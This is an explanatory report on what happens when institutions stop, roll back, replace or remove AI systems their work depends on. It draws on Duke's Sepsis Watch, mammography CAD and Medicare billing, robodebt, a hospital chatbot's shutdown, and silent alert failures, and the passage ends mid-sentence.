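# Replacing, rolling back and removing AI systems that institutions have built their work around

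## What changes when an institution changes its AI system

Hospitals, banks, public agencies and companies use AI systems to score cases, flag problems and draft documents, and their staff arrange work around the results. An AI system becomes an *embedded system* once people, procedures or records rely on its outputs. Such systems rarely last as long as the institutions that use them. Suppliers retire old versions, models make errors that are expensive to fix, regulators object, and budgets shrink. The institution then has to go back to an earlier version, replace the system or stop using it. It may also have to move staff, rewrite procedures and decide again who is responsible for what.

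### One alert in an emergency department

Sepsis is a deadly but treatable complication of infection. Early diagnosis matters a great deal, but sepsis is hard to diagnose. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a system called Sepsis Watch to find it sooner among the roughly 200 patients who came to its emergency department each day. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues described the project in 2020 in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Every hour, a neural network used each patient's history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to estimate their risk of sepsis on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate scripts checked every five minutes for patients who already met the clinical criteria for sepsis. A tablet application showed these patients on black cards and those at high risk on red ones.

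The tablet went to a nurse on the rapid response team, which cares for patients throughout the hospital. The nurse telephoned an emergency physician about every black or red card. If the physician reviewed the patient and confirmed the need for treatment, the patient went onto a treatment list that tracked the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. The nurse also used a template to write a note in the patient's record so that the admitting doctor could finish whatever remained. At the end of each 12-hour shift, the nurse handed over both the tablet and the job.

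Suppose Duke had then removed the whole system. The cards, which covered about 21 patients on an average day, would disappear, and there would be no reason for the phone calls. Rapid response nurses had had minimal contact with emergency physicians before the launch, and staff spent nearly a dozen hours a week building that relationship in the four weeks leading up to it. The note template and the weekly reports would need rewriting. The reports counted patients by the application's own lists (the share of patients on the treatment list who got antibiotics within three hours, for example). The committee of nurses, physicians and administrators that used them to oversee sepsis care would need another way to choose which patients to count. Someone would also have to decide whose job it now was to look for sepsis.

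The team chose the *threshold*, the score above which a system's output triggers an action, partly for accuracy and partly to keep high-risk alerts to at most four an hour, which they judged right for a single nurse. A new model with a different spread of scores would need a new threshold, and adding a second nurse would also change the calculation.

The hospital estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and trainees. Sendak and colleagues, many of whom worked on the system, did not report how patients fared. Their account is good evidence of how much work came to depend on the alert, but it doesn't show whether patients would have been worse off without it.

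### Model, system and routine

This section distinguishes the model, the system and the routine. At Duke, the *model* was the trained network that turned patient data into a number. The *system* was the model plus the technical parts around it: the link to the health record, the threshold, the application and the pages for monitoring the data. The *routine* was the pattern of work that several people repeated, including both the written procedure and their informal habits.

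Duke's staff changed the model, the application and the nurses' routine more or less separately. Before the launch, the developers dropped one of the model's two statistical components with little loss of performance, and the nurse's job stayed as planned. In January 2019 they updated the application so that nurses could comment on any patient and write 200 characters instead of 80. At first the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. This worked badly, so the rapid response nurse began to call the bedside nurse directly, which required no change to the network or its threshold.

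The separation isn't perfect, though. The model's inputs included things clinicians do when they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or measuring blood lactate. An alert can prompt those actions for a patient who never develops sepsis, and the actions then appear in the record. Anyone who retrains the model on later records trains it partly on the consequences of its own alerts. Sendak and colleagues listed this as an unsolved difficulty in updating the model.

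A system can also fit the official description of a task but not the routine that staff follow. *The anatomy of clinical decision-making* (Becker and Hoyer, 2024) follows a decision-support system through 27 months of fieldwork in the intensive care unit of a large academic hospital. The researchers observed that deciding whether a patient could leave the unit was a drawn-out process involving several people in different places and at different times, whereas the system's designers had assumed that one doctor decides at one moment. A better model with the same design would have had the same mismatch. Anyone planning a change therefore needs a description of what the routine consists of, which the software documentation won't provide.

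### What a routine consists of

In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) argued that organisational routines, usually seen as inert habits, generate change as well as stability. They explained how by distinguishing two aspects of every routine. The *ostensive* aspect is the pattern people have in mind, and the *performative* aspect is the specific actions that specific people take at a specific time and place. A routine needs both, because people could not recognise or repeat the activity without a pattern, and nothing would happen unless they performed it.

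The pattern and its performances also affect each other. People use the pattern to guide what they do, to account for it afterwards and to refer to it in conversation. Their performances create the pattern, maintain it and sometimes modify it, because circumstances differ and people adjust. Usually the adjustment is small and serves to get the same result as before, but occasionally others adopt it and the pattern changes.

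The place of artefacts, such as forms, written procedures and software, took longer to settle in the theory. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, recounts that the two theorists at first left artefacts out of their model because researchers had so often mistaken the written procedure for the routine. Some readers concluded that people could act, and patterns emerge, without artefacts. Luciana D'Adderio's work in 2011 brought artefacts back into the model. In the current view, artefacts shape both the pattern and the performances to a degree that varies from case to case, and a written rule completely determines what people do only in theory.

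At Duke the pattern was roughly "a card turns red, the nurse calls, the physician decides", and the performances were thousands of separate shifts and calls. The artefacts included the tablet, the note template, the list of phone numbers and, later, a standardised paper template that the designers hadn't provided but the nurses began using alongside the tablet. The January 2019 update built more of what the nurses needed into the application without trying to eliminate the paper. A habit had therefore produced an artefact that helped to reshape the software. The paper template would still exist if the application were deleted, and the nurses would still remember it if the 2018 version were reinstalled.

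When managers change an AI system, they directly change only the artefact. Changes to the work around it depend on people and may not go as planned. Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, used a failed software implementation to argue that designing an artefact is not the same as designing the pattern of action around it. A procedure manual is also a poor guide to what a change will disturb because, according to Herrmann (2026) in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, everyday work only partly reflects management's regulations and rests more on conventions that develop gradually among the staff.

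*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study of the same Duke system, found that installing it broke existing social arrangements, which people had to repair before the technology could work as intended. The rapid response nurses did most of this work, including mediating across professional hierarchies, and others on site often overlooked it. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society conversation based on that report, includes the example of nurses drawing on what they knew of the team's schedules. The two sources are closely related and cover only one hospital, and two of the speakers had worked on Sepsis Watch. Still, the sources suggest that installing a system takes work that a budget for new software would probably omit. They also suggest that what nurses learn in doing it, such as whom to call and when, could outlast the software.

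### Stop, rollback, replacement and removal

People use these words loosely, and the looseness hides a practical difference in what ought to return to its earlier state.

A *stop* takes a system out of operation, temporarily or permanently. It succeeds if the outputs cease, even if no system is brought back. The work then either waits or continues through a *fallback*, the way it gets done while the system is unavailable. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects to the picture of a button because a switch is a technical artefact, whereas stopping is an institutional practice. He argues that the hard parts are deciding who may stop a system, on what evidence, and what counts as a safe state afterwards.

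His simplest example is an escalator, where pressing the button is generally safe. An alert system is harder to stop safely, because once physicians expect a call about every high-risk patient, they may mistake a dead system for a quiet shift. Duke's system was available for 99.34% of its six-month pilot, so it was unavailable for about 29 hours. The *interruption cost* is the harm and expense that follow from such a gap, and an institution bears it whether or not the system was faulty.

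A *rollback* is meant to restore a known state, which may be an earlier version of the system, its earlier settings, or the way people worked before it. Engineers can restore last month's model and threshold and check that they have done so, but restoring last month's way of working is a different kind of task, because staff have had a month's experience since then and some may have reorganised their day around the newer version.

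In a *replacement*, an institution switches to a different model or system rather than returning to an earlier one. After some disruption, work should return to normal, with similar cases reaching similar people at a rate they can handle. Institutions can test for this before the change by *parallel running*, which means operating the old and new systems on the same cases and comparing the results. Duke had no old model to compare, but it ran Sepsis Watch silently on live data for three months before any nurse acted on it.

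*Removal* means ending the use of a system without replacing it with a comparable one. The task should then return to people or to an older tool. This is the hardest change for an institution, because it needs enough people who can still do the task. *Deskilling*, the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a system has taken it over, can make a removal fail even when the institution has plenty of staff.

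An institution can make several of these changes in turn. A hospital might stop a system on Monday, roll it back to an earlier version on Tuesday and replace it the following year. The decision may also come from outside the institution, as when the US government told its agencies to stop using Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

### Two views of the exchange

On one view, an institution can replace a well-built system, like any other component, with anything that meets the engineers' specification for inputs and outputs. Duke's experience gives this some support. The nurse saw a coloured card and didn't need to know what sort of network produced it, and the developers could simplify that network without redesigning the nurse's job. Feldman and colleagues describe a similar tradition in the economics of the firm, in which scholars treat routines as black boxes and assume that people execute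 them as designed. If that assumption holds, and the outputs keep their form and meaning, the work should stay much the same.

The opposing view is that replacing a system always changes the practice. People have built expectations, shortcuts and working relations around the old system, through mechanisms that also make the arrangement hard to change, and they bring all of these to the new system at once. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) takes a similar position on withdrawal. He argues that governance frameworks implicitly treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown, but that removing a system seldom restores the conditions that existed before it. Removal leaves behind *residue*, which consists of categories, records, habits and unrepaired harms. "Seldom" is a weaker claim than "always", and Frimpong supports it more with plausible mechanisms and two illustrative cases than with before-and-after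 measurements.

As they stand, both views are too easy to defend. If every exchange that goes wrong proves that the system was badly built, no failure could ever count against the component view. To make that view testable, its defender has to state beforehand what "well-built" means, for instance that the number of alerts, their timing and the kinds of error will stay within given limits. The "always alters" view is too easy to confirm, because people perform a routine somewhat differently from one day to the next even with the same software, so some difference will turn up after any exchange. To matter, an alteration would have to exceed this ordinary variation in who does which task, how long it takes, which cases get attention or what enters the record.

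### An invented benefits office

Some of these changes are easier to judge with numbers from a hypothetical office that receives 100,000 benefit claims a year. An AI system scores each claim and helps one of five reviewers check it. Each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, so the office has 8,000 hours of review time. A review takes 4 minutes with the system and 20 without it. Claims that score above a threshold go to separate investigators, who can handle 5,000 a year.

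With the system running, the five reviewers need 4 minutes for each of the 100,000 claims, or about 6,667 hours, which is 83% of their available hours. Without it, the same claims would take about 33,333 hours, the work of nearly 21 people. Five people reviewing unaided would finish 24,000 claims in a year and leave 76,000 waiting.

The office could absorb a short stop much more easily. It has about 1,333 spare hours, and each claim reviewed by hand takes 16 minutes longer than usual, so the spare hours cover the extra time for about 5,000 claims. That is a twentieth of the year's intake, or about 18 days without the system if claims arrive evenly. The office could still clear the year's work by December, provided nobody falls ill and the reviewers don't need the spare time for other work. Even so, the delay could matter to claimants waiting for payment.

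The investigators can take only one claim in twenty, so the office also has to keep its threshold high enough to flag no more than 5% of claims, much as Duke limited its alerts to what one nurse could handle. The 5% limit reflects how many investigators the office employs and doesn't measure how many claims are wrong.

On the component view, the 20 minutes is a constant that the office can use for planning. On the practice view, the figure applies to reviewers who checked claims by hand every day, so after some years with the system the office would have to measure it again before relying on it.

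## How work settles around a system and holds it in place

The invented benefits office has too few reviewers to work for long without its AI system. That shortage can keep the system running even if the reviewers dislike or distrust it. Other arrangements have the same effect, and most are harder to see than a staff shortage.

### Staffing, authority and reports

When managers cut posts because a system has taken over part of the work, they save the salaries every year. To remove the system, they would have to find that money again and hire people to do the work. In some breast screening programmes, for example, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so that one may catch what the other missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) mentions a large European trial that compared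 two readers with a single reader helped by software. A programme that switched to the single reader would have to double its human readings to go back. American clinics used the same kind of software to assist a radiologist who was reading the mammogram anyway. They would not have had to hire anyone to replace it, so staffing doesn't explain why they kept it for so long.

A system can also change who has to do the checking. Australia's automated debt system, known as robodebt, and Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, both searched for people who had received too much in benefits, and both wrongly targeted thousands. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two systems reversed the burden of proof, so that accused people had to show they had not been overpaid, instead of the agency having to show that they had. This moved part of the agency's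 work to people outside it, and an agency that gives up such a system has to take that work back. Both systems ran for years despite government reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The agencies also stood to lose money and damage their reputations by stopping, so it is hard to say how much the shifted work contributed to keeping the systems in use.

Authority changed more gently at Duke University Hospital. Without a red card from Sepsis Watch, a nurse who phoned an emergency physician would have to rely on personal judgement to justify the call to someone higher in the professional hierarchy.

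Managers at Duke also wrote reports in the system's own terms. Without the application's lists, anyone checking whether patients were worse off would therefore need another way to count them, preferably one already in use before the change.

### How mammography software spread

Payment rules can keep a system in use even when nobody's job depends on it. The best-documented case is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to accept or dismiss. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare raised its payment for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.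 Ridley reported in *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* that Medicare use grew by 91% in the four years to 2008.

The fee probably contributed a good deal to the growth, as the timing suggests, but clinics were also moving from film to digital mammography in those years. Roughly nine in ten digital facilities had CAD by 2008, and some may have bought it together with their digital equipment. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, the share of screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. That rise reflects both changes, so it can't be used to separate the fee's effect from that of the new equipment.

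Early studies had shown that computer-aided detection (CAD) software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Lehman and colleagues asked whether radiologists in ordinary practice did better with it. They compared 495,818 digital screening mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The mammograms came from 323,973 women at 66 facilities and were read by 271 radiologists. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening.

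| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers the radiologist flagged) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (share of cancer-free examinations the radiologist cleared) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. The last row is more worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software, and the gap was statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this result came from a subgroup. The gap may have arisen because radiologists took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to call a visible abnormality suspicious when CAD had failed to mark it.

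Radiologists found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to a milk duct) when they used computer-aided detection, 1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9 without it. Many of these cases might never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't clearly a benefit.

The study is limited because mammograms were not randomly assigned to CAD, and clinics may have used it more for difficult ones. The comparison did adjust for age, time since the last mammogram and several other factors. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the results, so the data don't support the idea that radiologists only needed time to learn it.

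Supporters' most optimistic estimate was that computer-aided detection (CAD) would raise sensitivity by 20%. The researchers calculated that even then, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer per 1,000 women with CAD's help.

### Payment after the evidence

Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the national cost at more than $400 million a year. Their other figures imply about 26 million CAD-assisted screenings a year, which would make the average fee around $15. There were also costs beyond the fee. The ASCO Post, a cancer-care newspaper, reported some $279 million in Medicare costs associated with CAD over several years. Supplemental fees made up $163 million, and the rest went on follow-up tests and treating ductal carcinoma in situ.

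Doubts about CAD predated the 2015 study. In 2005, the Institute of Medicine said it needed more information before drawing conclusions about CAD's effect, and critical studies from community practice began appearing in 2007. In a commentary accompanying the 2015 study, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, called for Medicare to stop covering CAD. The Hospitalist published an adapted version titled *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. In March 2016, 92% of digital facilities still used the software, about the same as in 2008. The 2015 study had been out for only half a year, too short a time to have much effect, but the earlier criticism had been public for years.

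The separate fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) disappeared when the billing codes changed. EmblemHealth (2016), a health insurer, told doctors that the two CAD codes would end on 1 January 2017 and that new mammography codes would include CAD. Medicare's bulletin MLN Matters describes a screening examination as "including CAD when performed". A clinic would now get the same payment whether or not it used the software.

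CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), from the American Medical Association's coding guide, explains the change by saying that mammography now typically included CAD and that combined codes reflected "the current standard of care". Poor results were not part of the official reason. The change took away the financial reward for using CAD, but it also made the software part of the definition of the examination. Researchers had measured the spread of CAD from Medicare billing records, but the combined codes cover the examination with or without CAD, so they can't show whether a radiologist used it.

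Medicare had trouble changing even the codes. According to CMS's *FAQ Mammography Services Coding Direct Digital Imaging*, its claims system couldn't properly process the new codes in 2017, so doctors had to keep reporting the old Medicare codes with altered descriptions. This may be why UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution* dates the end of Medicare payment for CAD to 2018 instead of 2017.

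If payment alone had kept CAD in use, clinics should have begun to drop it once the fee was gone. The 2016 survey came too early to test this. One reason to expect some clinics to keep it is that American courts judge negligence by the "standard of care". A radiologist who misses a cancer while working as most colleagues do can point to ordinary practice, whereas one who had switched the software off would have to defend that choice. This protection holds even if the software doesn't work, as long as other radiologists use it. How many radiologists reasoned this way is unknown, so this is only a plausible motive.

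The breast screening specialists Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee saw the same pattern starting again with newer AI. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports their 2022 warning that radiologists felt pressure to use and promote tools still unproven in population-level studies. They wanted Medicare to tie payment to better outcomes for patients. In RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening*, Lehman notes that laboratory tests use collections with an unusually high share of cancers, and that their results are unlikely to translate directly to community clinics. A payer that waits for evidence from ordinary practice avoids creating a fee that it will later struggle to withdraw.

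### Why organisations keep or drop systems

*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes three phases through which an organisation's choices become hard to reverse. At first the organisation has a wide range of options. Then some event sets off self-reinforcing effects, in which each use of an option makes further use more attractive: people get better at it, other practices come to fit it, coordination gets easier because everyone follows the same rules, and people expect others to continue. Finally the organisation is locked in, and may stay so even when a better option is available. The paper is theoretical, so it helps classify cases but doesn't measure how often lock-in occurs.

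CAD fits this account only in part. The expectation that other radiologists would use it and the billing code that followed from its popularity both seem self-reinforcing. The Medicare fee doesn't, because Congress and Medicare created it from outside and could change it the same way. Someone planning a removal can ask whoever made a rule to amend it, but nobody in particular is responsible for what a whole profession expects.

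In *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions* (2011), Furneaux and Wade surveyed senior information systems managers at US organisations about whether they intended to stop using a system. Managers more often intended to stop when the system couldn't do what they needed, when support for it was hard to get and when it had few technical links to other systems. The finding about technical links is the most relevant to embedding. However, the survey measured only intentions, and a manager may intend to drop a system for years without doing so.

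Researchers in medicine and public health call this problem *de-implementation*, which means abandoning practices that are harmful, unproven or worse than an alternative. *A scoping review of de-implementation frameworks and models* (Walsh-Bailey, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) found 27 frameworks for studying it in thirty years of publications. Only 13 of the 27 articles applied their framework in empirical research, and only one of those was a randomised trial.

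The review shows that ineffective practices also persist outside software. D.A.R.E., a drug-education programme for schools, is still offered in every US state and more than 50 countries, despite evidence that it is ineffective and possibly counterproductive. An ineffective AI system that stays in use may be another example of this wider problem rather than the result of anything specific to AI.

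### Systems that institutions did drop

There is also a good deal of evidence against this. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, 2026) describes a chatbot at a government hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. Staff used "ChatAI", a pseudonym, to look up rosters, drug information and hospital guidelines on their phones. In a successful pilot in the emergency department, it cut the time to find someone on the roster from two or three minutes to between five and ten seconds. The hospital launched it more widely in December 2023, but bought only 1,000 licences for about 6,000 staff.

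Most of the early licences went to senior physicians, many of whom saw no need for the chatbot because they had computers in their offices. The project team moved licences to residents, junior doctors and nurses who spent the day walking around the hospital, and activations and queries rose fourfold. By then, however, the outside agency that managed the hospital's computing had begun to require approval for every upload of hospital data. The staff who kept the chatbot's content up to date had never gained any obvious benefit from doing so, and now they had to fill in extra forms as well. The approvals couldn't keep pace with the requests.

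ChatAI's worst setback came around July 2024, when the hospital moved to a new roster application. The application had no tool for connecting to ChatAI, and government rules also blocked the connection. Users looked up rosters more than anything else, and many switched to the new application. Some departments were already sharing documents through a new folder system that also worked on phones. The project team compared the costs with the benefits and recommended closure, and the hospital shut ChatAI down on 28 February 2025.

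Yeow draws on 16 interviews and the minutes of 19 meetings, a solid basis for the order of events at one hospital. ChatAI relied on the roster, the folders and the secure cloud that hosted it, but hardly anything relied on ChatAI. People who call a system "embedded" or "integrated" often don't distinguish between these two kinds of reliance. Only reliance on the system makes it hard to remove, while its own reliance on other systems makes it easier to shut down, sometimes by accident.

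American hospitals have dropped tools for equally ordinary reasons. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, executives describe several:

- FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before the tool went live, because installing it was far more complex than the hospital group had been told to expect.
- Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual guide to care that fewer than 100 patients a month used. In 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options existed.
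- City of Hope in California stopped using a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns, and built its own.

These are brief accounts from the people in charge, who have reason to present a retirement as good judgement. They also cover different events. FMOL abandoned a purchase, while City of Hope replaced its system and the AI-assisted task continued. Only Baptist seems to have removed a working system, and few people had come to rely on it. John Muir Health kept several disappointing pilots because the vendors were still improving them, so institutions can keep a weak system because they hope it will improve as well as because they depend on it.

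Dependence on an outside company can also make a system fragile. In *Discontent and Discontinuation*, Piehl, Janssen and colleagues interviewed 17 people about a Dutch decision aid for prostate cancer patients, which was discontinued despite high expectations. They found that regulatory changes and dependence on an outside company had created new coordination demands and economic constraints.

The largest collection comes from government. Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Taken at face value the number suggests that cancellation is common, but 30 of the 61 had never got past a pilot. Three ended during development and nine after testing, and 18 were bans or moratoriums, many on police use of facial recognition, that the researchers counted as pre-emptive. (Some of the police forces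 may in fact have tried it.)

The other 31 cancellations came after a system was in use. Of these, 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge and 17 involved critical or investigative media coverage, with some overlap. Across all 61 cases, doubts within government about whether the system worked contributed to 31 decisions to cancel, more than any other factor. So institutions do act on evidence of failure, but once a system is running they often need outside pressure too.

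### Why some are easier to drop

ChatAI's users could get their information elsewhere on the same day. This is probably the most important difference between ChatAI and the scoring system in the hypothetical benefits office, where nobody has time to review every claim by hand. How hard a system is to remove depends on whether people can handle the same volume of work another way, and has little to do with how advanced the system is.

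It also matters whether the people who pay for a system decide whether to keep it. The hospital's management paid for ChatAI's licences, hosting and support, and could end all three. With CAD, insurers paid, clinics collected the fee and women bore the consequences of missed cancers and unnecessary tests. If a clinic had switched CAD off, the insurer would have kept the savings. Robodebt's errors harmed benefit recipients, who had to organise and go to court before those errors cost the government money.

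Failure was also easier to see with ChatAI than with CAD. Anyone could count how rarely staff opened ChatAI, but a radiologist can't tell from daily work that CAD isn't helping. Only about four in 1,000 examinations involve a cancer, so a difference of a few percentage points in sensitivity amounts to less than one cancer a year for most radiologists. Lehman and colleagues needed more than 600,000 mammograms to look for such a difference. A heavily used system that doesn't help is therefore likely to last longer than a moderately useful one that staff can be seen to ignore.

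### The missing systems

Researchers who study how systems become hard to remove mostly choose ones that have lasted, which can make the problem look more common than it is. Suppose institutions adopt 100 systems. Half are easy to remove, with a 50% chance of ending each year, and half are hard to remove, with a 5% chance. After three years about 49 remain, and 43 of those, or 87%, are hard to remove. A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that nearly all systems are hard to remove.

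A catalogue of cancellations is biased in the opposite direction. In the same example, 51 of the 100 systems have ended, and 86% of those were easy to drop, so someone who read only the catalogue would think removal was seldom difficult. Real catalogues have a further bias. Redden and colleagues relied on experts, public documents and media reports, so their catalogue would probably omit a system that an agency quietly switched off but would almost certainly include one that ended in court.

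To avoid both errors, a study would have to follow every system from the day of purchase, including those that never reached daily use. There may be many of these. In 2021, one of Canada's largest academic hospitals had 87 AI projects and had integrated only four into its services. If other hospitals are similar, most AI projects could end without disturbing anyone's work, and the mechanisms that kept CAD in place apply to the small share that people use every day.

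## Finding out what depends on a system and keeping a way out

Before changing a system that people use every day, an institution needs to know how much of its work would change too. It can find out by listing everyone and everything that uses the system's output, asking who would notice its absence and how soon, testing how staff handle cases without it, and finally switching it off in one unit for a limited time. The later steps take more effort, but they reveal dependencies that the earlier ones miss. This procedure is better than relying on usage figures, which don't show whether people could work without the system.

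### Listing who uses the output

Access logs are a good place to start, because they record which people and programs collected a system's output, including programs that nobody remembers setting up. Microsoft's *Best practices when decommissioning Exchange 2010*, a guide to retiring an old email server, suggests searching the logs for outside systems that still send mail through it. The logs have to go back far enough to include applications that send mail only weekly or monthly. By the same reasoning, an AI system that feeds a quarterly report needs at least three months of logs.

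Whoever makes the list also has to follow the output beyond its first user. Slides published by the National Academies follow a note from an AI scribe, which is software that drafts a doctor's notes. The note feeds the patient's problem list, a registry and an analytics database. Another AI tool may later summarise the record and treat an error in the note as confirmed history. Only the doctor may ever open the scribe, but replacing it would change what goes into those records and the summary.

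Logs don't show what people do with an output once they have read it, so someone has to ask them. Some uses will be unofficial. *The AI Security Gap* reports a poll by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, in which 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, but only 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Staff are unlikely to admit to an unofficial use if they expect to be punished for it.

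People find unplanned uses for approved systems too. *Opportunities and Challenges Associated with the Pilot Implementation of Clinical Decision Support* describes a rural hospital where staff could still see patient information through a decision-support app when the medical record system unexpectedly went down. A manager who decided to remove the app based only on its specification would have unknowingly removed this backup.

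For the invented benefits office, the list might look like this:

| User | What they use the score for | First sign that the system has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers | Checking each claim in 4 minutes | An empty screen, within minutes |
| Investigators | Their queue of claims above the threshold | An empty queue, after days or weeks |
| Team leader (unofficial) | Giving low-scoring claims to trainees | No scores to sort by, the next morning |
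| Finance department | A monthly forecast of overpayments | A gap in the report, up to a month later |
| Auditors | A yearly sample of flagged claims | Too few claims to sample, up to a year later |

The last column assumes that the system stops completely. If it kept running but gave every claim a low score, the reviewers would see a normal screen. The investigators would probably notice first, when they ran out of work.

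### Alerts that failed silently

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that reminded clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. In 2009 the alert stopped working for 850 days. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the failure to two extra conditions in the rule, one on the patient's gender and one on smoking status. Someone had apparently added them by accident and hadn't specified which values should count, so no child could meet them. The alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working.

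The researchers estimated that the hospital missed 176,708 lead alerts, or about 208 a day. The number of children affected was much lower, because the same alert could appear several times during one visit. In 2011 someone removed the extra conditions. The hospital's change log recorded neither edit, and the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

The researchers had gone looking for such failures because they found one by chance. In February 2013 one of them was demonstrating an alert for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid, and it didn't appear. The hospital had changed its internal code for the drug in November 2009, and nobody had updated the alert. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alerts dwindled instead of stopping all at once. Over more than three years, an estimated 9,774 of 33,293 expected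 alerts failed to appear.

Users were much quicker to report alerts that appeared when they shouldn't. After one software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users complained immediately.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 medical information officers at American healthcare organisations, 27 of whom had seen at least one malfunction. The officers most often said that malfunctions were found through users' reports, which 24 of them cited, while only six cited reviews of performance reports. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the officers could only report malfunctions that somebody had found.

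People may still need a system even if nobody reports missing it. If an alert that a child is due for a test stops appearing, a doctor will notice only by remembering that the test is due, and a doctor who remembers can order it without the alert. The people who rely on an alert most are therefore the least likely to report its absence.

Doctors would also have been silent if they had all ignored the alert. Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts but not the number of missing lead tests, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right. The hospital could use laboratory records to count how many two-year-olds were tested before, during and after the 850 days. A fall in testing would suggest that doctors had depended on the alert. Any institution with an old outage in its logs can make a similar comparison without switching anything off.

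To catch the next failure sooner, someone has to watch the output. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the Mayo Clinic does this for Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Four members of the data science team take month-long turns checking the output every Monday and Thursday. A check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong.

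One of their graphs shows how many predictions the model makes each day, normally around 80,000. A similar graph would have revealed the lead failure within days, but would have helped little with the slow decline in amiodarone alerts. To catch gradual changes, the Mayo team compares each input with the model's training data. When troponin tests, a type of blood test, seemed to be getting rarer, the team found that the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise, which was much the same fault as at Brigham and Women's. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* adds that changes to clinical recommendations, workflows and hospital policy can also make alerts malfunction, so an extra check after any of these seems worthwhile.

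### Testing people and switching the system off

Asking people whether they need a system gives useful but unreliable answers. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." That clinician could probably work without the flag, but the clinician was answering from memory, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

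In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to go without them for four working days. The participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take. One, a private English teacher, had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

Testing people without the system replaces these guesses with measurements. The institution takes past cases whose correct outcome it knows, hides the system's output and records how long people take and what they get wrong. They should also do a similar set with the system for comparison. The test should include people who joined after the system arrived and may never have done the task alone. If each of the five reviewers in the benefits office did 30 claims by hand, the test would take 50 hours in all. Those 150 claims would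 give a reasonable estimate of the time per claim but not of the error rate. If the reviewers got 8 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 10%.

The most direct test is to switch the system off. Microsoft's engineers did this with rarely used servers whose owners they couldn't identify, and waited to see who complained. *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* reports that about 15% of all machines were unused, far more than the engineers had expected. The method works for a server whose owner will notice that it is gone. If the engineers had switched off the lead alert, however, they would have heard no complaints and concluded that nobody needed it.

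A switch-off trial in a hospital or a benefits office has to measure the effect on the work as well as the number of complaints. Staff in one unit work without the system for a fixed period while a similar unit keeps it, and someone records delays, errors and workarounds in both. The counts should come from records that don't depend on the system. If a missed case could be dangerous, the system can keep running with its output hidden from staff, while someone outside the unit monitors it and steps in when staff overlook something serious.

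The diary study by Oh and colleagues was small, and six of the ten participants were students, but several of its details are useful for planning a trial:

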